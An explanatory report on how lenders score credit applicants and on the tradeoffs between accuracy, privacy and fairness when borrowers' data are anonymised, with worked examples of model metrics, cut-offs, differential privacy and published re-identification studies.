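# Privacy and accuracy in automated credit decisions

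## How lenders score applicants and what anonymising their data means

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Banks, card issuers and online lenders rely on it to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. They build their models from past borrowers' records, including incomes, debts, addresses and missed payments. These records are sensitive, and altering them before anyone works with them can make a leak less harmful, but each alteration may also destroy some of the information that separates people who repay from people who do not. Lenders also keep certain facts, above all sex and race, out of the decision itself. How much either practice reduces accuracy depends on how the lender processes an application.

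### From application to decision

Pena (2024), in *A Consumer Centred Investigation of Differentially Private Risk Assessment Models*, reconstructed how British lenders assess applicants from interviews with seven people who had worked in or with the industry, including lenders, a former director of the regulator and a manager at a credit bureau. The applicant fills in a form, and the lender asks a credit bureau for the applicant's file, which holds other lenders' reports of how that person has handled debt. The lender combines the form and the file with any information it already has about the applicant and feeds everything into a risk model, which returns a score. It then applies its credit policy, a set of rules that turns the score into a refusal or an offer with a particular limit and interest rate. Lenders send their customers' repayment records back to the bureau, so the new loan becomes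 part of the file that later lenders use.

Online lenders automate most of their assessment of applicants. *FSL-BDP* (Amed, Sen and Banerjee, 2026) describes software that first checks basic eligibility (age, earlier defaults, place of residence) and whether the applicant is already a customer. Existing customers with strong scores may go straight through. For everyone else, the software screens for fraud and estimates income before running the risk model.

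The main output of that model is the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period. Lenders commonly count a loan as defaulted if the borrower falls 90 days behind within the first 12 months. This definition is crude because someone who stops paying in month 14 counts as a good borrower. It also treats early and late defaults within the year the same, although early ones usually cost the lender more.

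To estimate PDs, a lender needs past loans whose outcomes it knows. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaMIR*, a public benchmark for default prediction, that a working credit model can learn only from loans that have matured, months or years after the lender made them. The lender therefore scores new applicants with a model trained on past borrowers. It also knows outcomes only for applicants it accepted, since refused applicants have no loan to repay. Applicants with a thin file, meaning too little credit history for a reliable score, are harder still to assess, and some lenders try to fill the gap with telephone or utility bills.

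The standard method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics of the applicant and converts the total into a probability. Many lenders have moved to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The newest methods are tabular foundation models, large networks that their makers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A lender then needs to supply only a set of its own past loans as examples. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods, including all three of these kinds, on 14 sets of loan data.

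Lenders use the PD to price a loan as well as to decide whether to approve it. Akkinepally and Sharma (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Credit Risk Model*, give the usual formula for expected loss, which is the PD times the amount outstanding at default times the share of that amount that the lender fails to recover. If a borrower would owe 5,000 at default and the lender would lose 60% of it, the expected loss is 60 at a PD of 2% and 240 at a PD of 8%. The lender has to recover the difference through interest or fees. Pena's interviewees described net present value models, which estimate what borrowers at each level of risk are worth to the lender and so shape its credit policy. British lenders must also run a separate affordability check, which tests whether the applicant's income covers the repayments and which a person with a good score can fail.

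### Ranking, calibration and the trouble with plain accuracy

Suppose a model gives five applicants PDs of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the applicants at 10% and 30% later default.

The most common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Two defaulters and three repayers make six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly but ranks the repayer at 20% as riskier than the defaulter at 10%, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Credit departments often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, or 0.67 here.

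Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual default rates. The AUC does not measure it. Halving every PD, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged. The five PDs average 13.4%, but 40% of the applicants defaulted. Five applicants are too few to judge calibration, but a lender that found the same gap among 5,000 would know that its PDs were far too low, however well they ranked people.

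The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0, so lower is better. The five applicants' score is 0.27. A model that gave all five a PD of 40% could not rank them and would have an AUC of 0.5, but its Brier score would be better, at 0.24. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) presents the Brier score as a measure of calibration. Baesens and colleagues describe it more precisely as a mix of calibration and the model's ability to tell borrowers apart, so the score alone cannot show which of the two has worsened.

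In their results, TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, ranked borrowers best, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the strongest gradient boosting method, and 0.715 for logistic regression. But TabPFN-3 understated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. The AUC gap between logistic regression, long the industry's standard method, and the best model of 2026 is about 0.05, so a privacy method that lowered AUC by 0.05 would cancel the whole gain.

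Accuracy, the share of applicants a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide because most borrowers repay. Default rates in the 19 public datasets that Liashkov and colleagues assembled run from 3.2% to 40.9%. A rule that approved everybody would be 97% accurate on the dataset with the lowest rate and 59% accurate on the one with the highest, with no skill in either case. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (Tanna, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard models on about 307,000 loan applications to the lender Home Credit, about 8% of which ended in default. Three of the models reached 92% accuracy without flagging a single defaulter. Their AUCs, between 0.64 and 0.72, show that they had some ability to rank applicants by risk. They flagged nobody because the software's usual setting labels an applicant a defaulter only when the PD exceeds 50%, and almost no applicant has a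 PD that high.

A published AUC can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly. Liashkov and colleagues found that many public credit tables include columns that lenders filled in after the outcome, such as sums recovered from defaulters. Models trained on those columns reach AUCs that no lender could match when deciding on an application.

### Where to set the cut-off

The cut-off is the predicted risk above which the lender refuses an applicant, and it depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose a lender earns 100 on a loan that is repaid and loses 900 on a default. If the PD is *p*, the lender's average profit on the loan is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p*, which is zero when *p* is 10%. The lender should therefore set the cut-off at 10%, because loans with a higher PD lose money on average.

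Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. For a lender, this puts the cut-off at the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 100/1,000, or 10%. The cut-off changes with the costs. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the popular programming library scikit-learn, uses a well-known set of German loans in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. That gives a cut-off of one in six, or about 17%, still well below 50%.

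Refusing a good customer may cost less than the profit on the loan, because the lender can lend to somebody else. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) includes this correction. If 8% of applicants default on average, the replacement loan earns an average of 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = 20. The wrongful refusal then costs 80 instead of 100, and the cut-off drops to 80/980, or about 8.2%.

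These calculations assume that the probabilities of default (PDs) are calibrated. If a model understates risk by 1.4 percentage points, an applicant whose true risk is 11% is given a PD of 9.6% and gets a loan that loses money on average. Baesens and colleagues regard such a bias as less serious for approving loans than for managing the risk of a whole portfolio, and note that lenders can correct it in a separate calibration step. That seems right for a lender that recalibrates or sets its cut-off by rank, for example by refusing the riskiest quarter of applicants, but not for one that treats the raw PDs as accurate.

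### What a slightly worse ranking costs

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender with the 10% cut-off, and 80 of them would default. The table compares three models of the same applicants. Each sorts them into four bands by risk, and the lender accepts the two safer bands, 750 people in all. Model B is Model A with five defaulters and five repayers swapped across the cut-off. Model C instead has eight swaps, all among people the lender refuses anyway.

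| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters among the safest 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Defaulters among the next 250 | 18 | 23 | 18 |
| Defaulters among the next 150 (refused) | 22 | 17 | 30 |
| Defaulters among the riskiest 100 (refused) | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| AUC | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Bad loans granted | 28 | 33 | 28 |
| Good applicants refused | 198 | 203 | 198 |
| Profit | 47,000 | 42,000 | 47,000 |

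Moving from Model A to Model B lowers AUC by 0.014, the same as the gap between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost. With Model B, the lender refuses five applicants who would have repaid and lends to five others who cannot. Each swap adds a loss of 900 and forgoes a gain of 100, so the lender earns 5,000 less. Lending to all 1,000 applicants without any model would earn 20,000, and Model B loses nearly a fifth of the profit Model A added over that baseline. One of Pena's interviewees said that people who are refused but still need the money may go to lenders who charge more and treat them worse, and that some slide into a spiral of debt. A person who defaults has it recorded in their credit file.

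Model C has the same AUC as Model B and costs nothing. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) explains how this can happen. For any cut-off, the Youden index is the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses minus the share of repayers whom it refuses. The AUC is one half plus the average of this index over every share of applicants the lender might refuse, with each share counting equally. For the five applicants above, refusing the riskiest one, two, three or four gives an index of 0.50, 0.17, 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. The average over all possible shares is 0.33, which gives an AUC of 0.83. The Brier score also averages over cut-offs, but it gives equal weight to every level of risk, so a cut-off at 90% risk counts as much as one at 5%. Because a lender uses only one cut-off or a few, a small loss of AUC after anonymisation may be harmless or expensive, depending on whether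 the errors fall near the cut-offs it uses. Studies that report only the AUC do not show which.

Applicants nearest the cut-off have the most at stake. Pena came to the same view about models that add noise for privacy, expecting most consumers to notice little unless they were close to refusal. Ranking errors can also affect accepted borrowers. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) notes that a borrower's place in the ranking decides their rating class, which drives their interest rate and fees.

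Real figures are harder to find than worked examples. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) estimates that a 5% higher Gini is worth about 1.5 million zloty a month (about $500,000 at the time) and comes with a 3.5% higher acceptance rate. If the 5% is a relative increase, it matches the rise from Model B's Gini of 0.527 to Model A's 0.554. The estimate comes from one lending process and would change with loan volume and margin.

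### Ways of hiding data

Lenders can hide borrowers' data in several ways. *Data minimisation*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recommends that organisations building AI models use methods such as differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, federated learning, and training on synthetic or anonymised data. Older and simpler practices bring the total to seven.

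- Removing identifiers means deleting names, addresses and account numbers or replacing them with codes. If someone with extra information can reverse the codes, the data are only pseudonymised; they are anonymised when nobody can reasonably trace a record to a person.
- Grouping replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 37 with "35 to 39". A common target is k-anonymity, under which every record shares its identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others.
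- Adding noise means making small random changes to the data, the training or the results. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output, and a number called the privacy budget, or ε, fixes that limit: a smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.
- Synthetic data are artificial records that a lender draws from a model fitted to the real ones.
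- Federated learning leaves the records where they are. Several institutions train one model together and exchange updates to the model instead of borrowers' files.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted values without decrypting them.
- Dropping protected attributes takes traits on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate, such as sex or race, out of the model. Other permitted variables may still carry the same information; a postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for race.

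### Past borrowers and present applicants

People use "anonymising" for two things that have little in common. Suppose Anna defaulted on a loan she took in 2022, and Ben applies for one today. Anna's record is in the training data, but Ben's is not; he is the applicant the lender is about to assess.

Protecting Anna means keeping her record from the people who build or receive the model. Pena's interviewees described three layers of control over a credit model: the developers, an in-house team that checks their work, and independent auditors. Some lenders also pass data or models to outside firms. In its security advice, the ICO says that organisations may need to de-identify training data, or remove some features from them, before sharing them inside or outside the organisation. Akkinepally and Sharma warn that an analyst who works on the raw data may leak them, by accident or on purpose,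 and that a user of the finished model may be able to extract information about the borrowers whose data trained it. They built credit models on a platform that gave the analyst no direct access to the source records and used differential privacy to limit what the results could reveal. The finished models still scored individual borrowers from their own details.

Ben cannot be anonymous to the lender in this way, because it needs his name to fetch his bureau file, check for fraud and collect the debt. But it can withhold particular facts about him, such as his sex or age, from the model that sets his PD. In *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems*, an older text that survives on Wired-Gov, the ICO observed that not all financial and demographic details help to predict credit risk. Leaving out the unhelpful ones does not harm the ranking of applicants, but leaving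 out details that do predict default can.

The two kinds of hiding also cause different errors. If the lender blurs Anna's record and thousands like it, the model's estimate of how much a missed payment matters becomes less exact. This error can affect any applicant, but more training data will often reduce it. If the lender withholds a relevant fact about Ben, the model gives him the same PD as every applicant who matches him on the remaining facts, even where their true risks differ. More records of past borrowers will not correct this error.

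A lender can protect the people in its training data without withholding applicants' details from its model, and vice versa. If a bank trains on raw records but drops sex from the model, it does nothing for the privacy of Anna, whose record is in the training data. If it trains on synthetic records, it protects Anna, but it may still ask Ben, a new applicant, for every detail of his finances. It can also leave sex out of the model but keep it in a separate file, so that its staff can test whether the predicted probabilities of default are as well calibrated for women as for men. If the bank accepts Ben, his repayments will become training data for its next model, and he will then be in Anna's position.

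## Four views on hiding borrowers' data

People who argue about hiding borrowers' data often have different borrowers in mind. Privacy researchers mostly want to protect Anna, whose old loan helps train the model. Discrimination researchers and data protection authorities are more concerned with Ben, who is applying now. Lenders and credit economists worry that a lender who knows less will turn away good customers. These views conflict less often than they seem to, and a person can consistently hold two of them.

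### Protecting past borrowers costs almost nothing

A risk model has to learn, for example, that people who missed two payments default more often than people who missed none. Thousands of records show this, so including Anna's makes little difference. A method that hides only her contribution should therefore remove little information that the lender wants.

Differential privacy makes this idea exact. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors, began from a goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius set in 1977: a database should reveal nothing about a person that an outsider could not learn without it. As Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains, no useful database can meet that goal. Suppose somebody knows only that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then reveals Turing's height, even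 if he is not in it. Dwork therefore asks a narrower question, which is how much the risk to a person rises when that person's record joins the database. For every possible set of results, differential privacy requires that

P(result with Anna's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same with the two sides exchanged. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained without Anna's record would have a 20% chance of refusing a certain applicant. Adding her record can raise that chance to 22.1% at most. For a group of *k* people the limit becomes e^(*k*ε), which for a thousand borrowers is so large that it restricts nothing. The model may learn whatever a thousand late payers have in common, but almost nothing from Anna alone.

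Theorists have worked out what this protection costs. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, studied models whose error has no false minima in which training could get stuck. Logistic regression is one of them. If a lender has *n* past loans and the model has *d* weights, its error on new applicants exceeds that of the best possible model of its kind by roughly

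1/√*n* + √*d*/(ε*n*),

leaving out constants and an allowance for a small chance that the guarantee fails. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from a limited sample, and the second is the cost of privacy. With a hundred times as many loans, the first shrinks tenfold and the second a hundredfold. For 100,000 loans, 50 weights and an ε of 1, the privacy term is about 2% of the sampling term. For 1,000 loans and an ε of 0.1, it is more than twice as large. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then reached the same accuracy without extra computation. They concluded that privacy comes free under mild assumptions, provided the model has no more weights than the lender has records.

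That is a strong result for a large lender using logistic regression, but it does not cover gradient boosting or neural networks, whose training problems have a different mathematical structure. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report that the standard private method still leaves neural networks much less accurate than ordinary ones, even at moderate values of ε. They narrow the gap by protecting a record's inputs and leaving its label public, and they suggest credit tiers such as "subprime" as labels that need no protection. But in a default model, the label is whether the borrower defaulted, which is probably what Anna would most want hidden. Blumenstock and Kohli (2023), in *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services*, reject the general claim outright. They argue that strong privacy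 involves a tradeoff, and that a less accurate credit score can directly cost a lender money.

The ICO, a British regulator, applies similar reasoning to a practical example. Its *Case study* describes a lender, BankCo, that wants to share borrowers' records with other institutions without making anyone identifiable. BankCo adds modest noise to each person's age, income, assets and debts, so that most people's possible values overlap with somebody else's. Only the few who still stand out need heavier noise. The ICO accepts that too much distortion would damage risk modelling, but it does not report how well any model predicted default from the noisy records. BankCo also uses less noise than it otherwise would, on the grounds that only approved institutions can enter its secure system. It lets those institutions run any analysis they like, but Dwork's work gives reason for caution, because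 no table of noisy records can safely give very accurate answers to too many questions.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending in Britain, favours synthetic data for the same reason. According to the FCA's *Exploring Synthetic Data Validation*, such data preserve patterns while reducing the risk of identifying anyone. The ICO's *Synthetic data* guidance adds that deleting unusual records or adding noise to protect the people concerned may make the data less useful. All of these arguments work best for people who resemble many others.

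### Precision protects borrowers too

Lenders and credit economists start from the applicant who would have repaid and is refused anyway. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model a mortgage lender that cannot see an applicant's true risk. It sees a score, which is the true risk plus random error, and it knows how reliable scores are for each group of applicants. Its best estimate lies between the score and the group's average:

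estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average,

where *w* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in risk.

Suppose the group's average PD is 12%, the cut-off is 10% and an applicant's score indicates 6%. If *w* is 0.8, the lender's estimate is 7.2% and it approves the loan. If *w* is 0.3, the estimate is 10.2% and it refuses, because it is less able to tell this applicant from the rest of the group. Noise can therefore hurt safe applicants in risky groups, but it can also help risky applicants in safe groups. In a group with an average of 6%, an applicant whose score indicates 14% is refused when *w* is 0.8 and accepted when it is 0.3.

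Blattner and Nelson argue that in the United States the damage falls on minority and low-income applicants, whose scores are noisier mainly because their credit files contain less. A refusal also keeps the file thin, so the next score is no better. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the noise is missing information about Ben, so their argument applies directly to any rule that withholds facts about applicants. The harm that noise in Anna's data does to people with thin files has to be measured separately.

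Pena concluded from the industry interviews that lenders could also respond to less certain scores by tightening their credit policies, which would make credit harder to get. A lender interested only in average profit would have no reason to do this as long as its PDs were calibrated, because its average profit on a group of loans depends only on the group's average PD. Many lenders are more cautious, however. If a lender lowers its cut-off PD from 10% to 8% as a safety margin, it refuses everyone in between, although those loans would have made money on average.

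Supervisors have used similar reasoning to argue for letting lenders use more data. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) quotes Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who sees an opportunity for people with little credit history but enough cash flow to repay. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, says that rent, utility and bank account records can improve predictions most for people whom traditional scores serve badly. It also lists applicants' education and online shopping habits among the data that lenders might use. On this view, a rule that keeps such records from lenders protects the privacy of people with little credit history but leaves them without a loan.

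### A model that cannot see sex or race misjudges people

Some researchers on algorithmic fairness object to hiding applicants' sex from credit models. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have identical credit files, and 12% of the men and 8% of the women would default. A model without data on sex gives them all a 10% probability of default. If each borrower would owe 5,000 at default and the lender would lose 60% of that, the lender expects to lose 300 per person and prices the loans accordingly. The expected loss is actually 240 per woman and 360 per man, so the women pay for some of the men's defaults. If the model used sex, the lender would charge each group for its own risk.

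Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) make this case for American lending in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. They point out that the country's fair lending laws date from a time when loan officers used their own judgement, and forbidding them to consider race or sex was a natural way to stop prejudice. Software that sets prices from past repayments raises a different problem, because people with the same file may still differ in risk for reasons the file does not show. For example, some may be able to turn to family or friends in a bad month while others cannot. Coots and colleagues therefore see a conflict between two ideas of fairness: deciding without regard to race and sex, and charging similar prices to people who are equally likely to repay. They doubt that lenders can easily avoid this conflict by finding other variables that account for the hidden differences in risk.

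Correcting the error does not always help the group the law is meant to protect. At the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited, a blind model overestimated women's risk but underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so a model that used race would have charged Black borrowers more. Anyone who adopts the principle because it lowers prices for women must also accept this result.

Equal pricing for equal risk is only one meaning of fairness. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) surveys definitions that require equal approval rates, equal error rates or equally reliable predictions across groups, and notes that no model can satisfy all of them unless its predictions are perfect or trivial. The paper also argues that if lenders do not record race, even in a separate file for checks, discrimination becomes harder to find and some of it persists.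 This is a more modest point, which many supporters of blind models could accept.

### Some facts are off limits, however well they predict

In 2021 the European Commission proposed new rules on consumer credit, writing in the preamble that lenders should not assess applicants using health data, including data about cancer, or personal data from social media. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU institutions on privacy, went further in its *Opinion 11/2021 on the Proposal for a Directive on consumer credits* (2021). It recommended barring the use of every special category of data under EU law, such as ethnic origin and religion, as well as search queries and browsing records.

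The EDPS begins with data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs. From this it derives two conditions for lending: the data must have a clear relationship to the borrower's ability to repay, and their use must not have a disproportionate or unexpected effect on the person's rights. Searches for a divorce lawyer, for example, may well predict missed payments and so meet the first condition, but they fail the second because people do not expect a lender to read them. The EDPS argues that if lenders alone decide what is relevant, they will collect too much data and may use it to offer people expensive loans when they are most vulnerable.

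The EDPS also raises a practical doubt, citing the Commission's staff, who found it unclear how accurately such data predict repayment. Better evidence could remove that doubt, but it would not affect the claim that a cancer patient should not have to pay more for having cancer.

Protecting the training data does not meet this concern. Blumenstock and Kohli describe harm that comes from other people's data. In their example, the retailer Target worked out that a teenage girl was pregnant because she shopped like other pregnant customers, although she had never told the company. A lender could draw equally private conclusions about Ben from a model that perfectly protects Anna's data. Dwork accepts that what a database is designed to teach can harm people who are not in it. Datta and colleagues note that differential privacy does not determine which data companies should collect or how they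 should use them. Privacy researchers can therefore agree with the EDPS without changing their position, because differential privacy was not designed to answer those questions.

The cost of a ban falls on other borrowers. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files and 50 of them have an illness that raises their PD from 5% to 20%. With the same loan as before, a lender that knew who was ill would expect to lose 150 on each healthy applicant and 600 on each ill one, and with a cut-off of 10% it would refuse the ill applicants. A lender that did not know would expect to lose 172.50 on each applicant, so healthy borrowers would each pay about 22.50 more and ill ones could borrow on the same terms. Supporters of a ban regard this as a reasonable way to share misfortune. The head of a British policy research charity, whom Pena interviewed, argued more broadly that pricing by individual risk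 makes the poor pay more and that society should carry some of that risk.

### What evidence could change

The dispute over protecting past borrowers depends on how training with noise changes decisions near the cut-off. If boosted trees trained with noise on a typical lender's data approved almost the same people as ordinary ones, lenders would lose their main reason for refusing to add noise. If the trees trained with noise turned away noticeably more good applicants, privacy researchers would have to confine their claim to large lenders with simple models. The value of ε matters just as much. With a very large ε, a model could lose no accuracy but still let an attacker tell whether Anna's loan was in the training data, so it would not show that lenders can protect borrowers with little loss of accuracy.

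The economists' case depends partly on who the additional refusals affect. It would weaken if the errors fell evenly on all applicants and lenders kept their cut-offs unchanged. If the errors fell mostly on people with thin credit files, those who defend noise for the sake of borrowers would have to count the refusals as harm to borrowers too.

Blattner and Nelson found that adding protected attributes such as sex and race to a model makes its predictions only slightly more precise, while Coots and colleagues found that leaving them out produces wrong prices. Both can be true, because lowering every woman's estimated probability of default by one percentage point hardly changes the ranking of applicants but does change what women pay. It is not yet known whether the pricing error appears at most lenders, or whether better permitted data, such as bank account records, would remove it. If such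 data removed the error, a blind model could be fair by the standard of Coots and colleagues, and they would have little reason to use race or sex. If the error persisted, supporters of blind models would have to explain why women should go on paying too much.

Evidence could only partly change the views of those who support a ban. If browsing records added nothing to what bank accounts already show, lenders would have no reason to resist the EDPS. If they added a great deal for people with little credit history, a ban would keep some of those people from getting loans, and the EDPS would have to defend it on principle alone. Neither result would weaken the claim made on behalf of cancer patients. Its supporters might reconsider if lenders that could not see illness raised their prices sharply or stopped lending in places where many people are ill, because the ban would then hurt those it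 was meant to help. They would also need a stricter rule if models could infer illness from permitted data, such as the pharmacy payments in the bank account records that supervisors want lenders to use.

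## Whether anonymised borrowers can be identified

An outsider may be able to identify people in a loan file that has no names by matching the remaining columns to information the outsider already has. Researchers call this a linkage attack, and it requires no hacking and little skill.

### Finding Anna in a file without names

Suppose a lender sends an outside firm a file in which codes replace the borrowers' names, and only four of the borrowers live in LS6, a postcode district in Leeds.

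| Code | District | Birth year | Loan month | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7401 | LS6 | 1988 | March 2022 | 8,000 | Repaid |
| 7402 | LS6 | 1988 | May 2022 | 5,000 | Defaulted |
| 7403 | LS6 | 1991 | May 2022 | 5,000 | Repaid |
| 7404 | LS6 | 1993 | June 2022 | 12,000 | Repaid |

One of the firm's employees is Anna's neighbour, who knows that she was born in 1988 and took out a loan with this lender in May 2022. Four rows match Anna's district, two of those match her birth year, and only row 7402 also matches the month of her loan. The neighbour now knows how much Anna borrowed and that she defaulted. Someone with a second file that contains names, such as a shop's customer list, could run the same search for thousands of people at once.

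Statisticians call facts such as district, birth year and loan month quasi-identifiers. None of them identifies a person alone, but a combination of just a few may. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) reports that 44% of the people in the 2010 US census had a unique combination of age, sex and census block.

### The credit card study

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known test on financial data. It used three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in an undisclosed developed country. The records contained only the shop, day and price of each payment and a code linking each customer's payments, with no names or account numbers.

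The researchers took a customer, picked a few of their payments at random and counted how many customers in the file had made all of them. If only one had, they treated that customer as re-identified. In their example, the attacker knows that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. Only one customer visited both on those days, so the attacker can see the rest of Scott's purchases. Four payments were enough to single out 90% of customers, and knowing the approximate prices raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average. Women were easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low incomes.

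De Montjoye and colleagues then blurred the data by merging neighbouring shops into clusters of 350, replacing exact days with 15-day windows and putting prices into broad bands. Four payments now singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten still singled out more than 80%. Blurring makes each fact less informative, but an attacker can compensate by collecting more.

Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues, who are specialists in data protection, objected in the same journal (*Assessing data intrusion threats*, 2015) that the study had not linked any record to a named person, or shown that an attacker could collect the necessary facts about any given consumer. The file also covered only part of the country's population. Somebody who paid in cash, or with another bank's card, might have visited the same bakery and restaurant as Scott, so an attacker who did not know whether Scott was in the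 file could pick the wrong person.

In their reply, printed with the letter, de Montjoye and his co-author Alex Pentland described a bank that shares its customers' payments with a retailer whose loyalty scheme already holds names, dates and prices for some of the same purchases. They added that an attacker may well know where somebody banks, and that occasional cash payments only mean the attacker needs a few more facts.

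The critics are right that the 90% figure does not measure how many people a stranger could name. But the reply fits lending better, because a lender's data is most likely to go to credit bureaus, other lenders and data companies, which often hold named records on the same people.

### Hiding people in groups

The lender could protect Anna by grouping birth years into 1985–1994 and loan dates into half-years. All four rows in the table would then match what her neighbour knows, so the neighbour would have a one in four chance of picking hers.

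In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a comment first published in *Science* in 2016, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) blamed the card study's results on poor grouping. De Montjoye and colleagues had fixed their ranges in advance and blurred each column separately. A fixed range may contain only one person, and even if every range contains many people, a combination of ranges may still be unique. Software that enforces k-anonymity instead gathers similar records into groups of at least *k* and widens the ranges until all the records in a group share the same ones. An attacker who knows every quasi-identifier then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record.

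The card data were confidential, so Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, tested this on nearly four million discharges from Californian hospitals. The state had already masked some values, which the researchers replaced with plausible ones. An attacker who knew nine facts, including age, postcode, hospital and length of stay, could single out almost 75% of the records. Fixed ranges left 51 unique records even when every column was split into two halves. k-anonymity left none, and with groups of two it lost less information than the safest fixed ranges in their main comparison.

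De Montjoye and Pentland replied in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* (2016) that the hospital data bore no resemblance to modern datasets, which have far more details per person and on which such methods fail. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* also argues that coarser attributes stop protecting people when a dataset holds hundreds or thousands of observations about each of them. Both sides can be right, because lenders hold both kinds of data. A loan application with twenty columns resembles a hospital record, and a lender can group such applications. A year of bank transactions resembles the card data, and no two customers' transactions are similar enough to group without destroying most of the detail. Supervisors want lenders to use bank transactions for people with little credit history, so the borrowers the policy is meant to help would be the hardest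 to anonymise.

Grouping has other weaknesses, even for simple loan files. If all four borrowers in Anna's group had defaulted, her neighbour would learn that she had too, without knowing which row was hers. Sánchez and colleagues recommend also applying t-closeness, which requires the confidential values in each group to be distributed much as they are in the whole file. Applied to defaults, it would give every group nearly the same default rate, so the grouped columns could no longer help a lender predict who will default.

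The lender also has to guess what outsiders know. If Anna's neighbour knew that she had borrowed 5,000, only two of the four rows would fit. Cohen showed that the method can fail even if the lender treats every column as a quasi-identifier. Suppose software has hidden whether two otherwise identical borrowers own or rent their homes. If it hides only what is necessary, one must own and the other rent, because it would not have hidden two identical answers. An outsider can then reconstruct both records. This attack works only on software that hides no more than necessary, and Cohen knew of no common free package that guarantees this.

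Cohen's practical attack is harder to dismiss. Harvard and MIT had published records of students on their online learning platform, edX, after experts grouped the records so that each student matched at least four others. Cohen identified three of the students using LinkedIn profiles and estimated that thousands more might be identifiable.

### What a trained model reveals

Even if a lender shares only its model and not its file, an attacker can try to find out whether Anna's record was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, explain that models tend to make smaller errors on the records that trained them. The attacker must already know Anna's details and whether she defaulted. They enter her details, compare the predicted risk with the outcome, and guess that she was in the data if the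 two are unusually close. Learning this would reveal little if the lender were a large bank, but it might embarrass her if the lender served only people in financial trouble.

Researchers score such attacks by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the share of correct guesses minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. Yang and colleagues trained models repeatedly with and without particular records and found that the advantage varied between groups. The gap between the most and least exposed groups was 4.9 percentage points with ordinary training and 3.5 with differential privacy. These experiments used images of handwritten digits, so the figures don't measure the size of the risk for borrowers. The cause may still apply to borrowers, because the most exposed groups were those whose records changed the model most during training, and a borrower with a spotless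 file who unexpectedly defaults is likely to have that effect.

Differential privacy limits this attack whatever the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker thinks beforehand that Anna's record is as likely to be in the data as not. Under the strict form of the guarantee, the chance of a correct guess is then at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

If an attacker starts with even odds of guessing whether a borrower's record was used, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for an ε of 1 and 99.97% for an ε of 8. Real attacks may be much less accurate than these limits, but a lender that chooses an ε of 8 cannot rely on the mathematical guarantee to protect borrowers.

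### Guessing a hidden income

In attribute inference, an attacker uses known facts about a person to work out a missing one. This threatens applicants as well as past borrowers. If an applicant refuses to state their income, the bank may be able to estimate it from their debts, their credit limits and the size of the requested loan.

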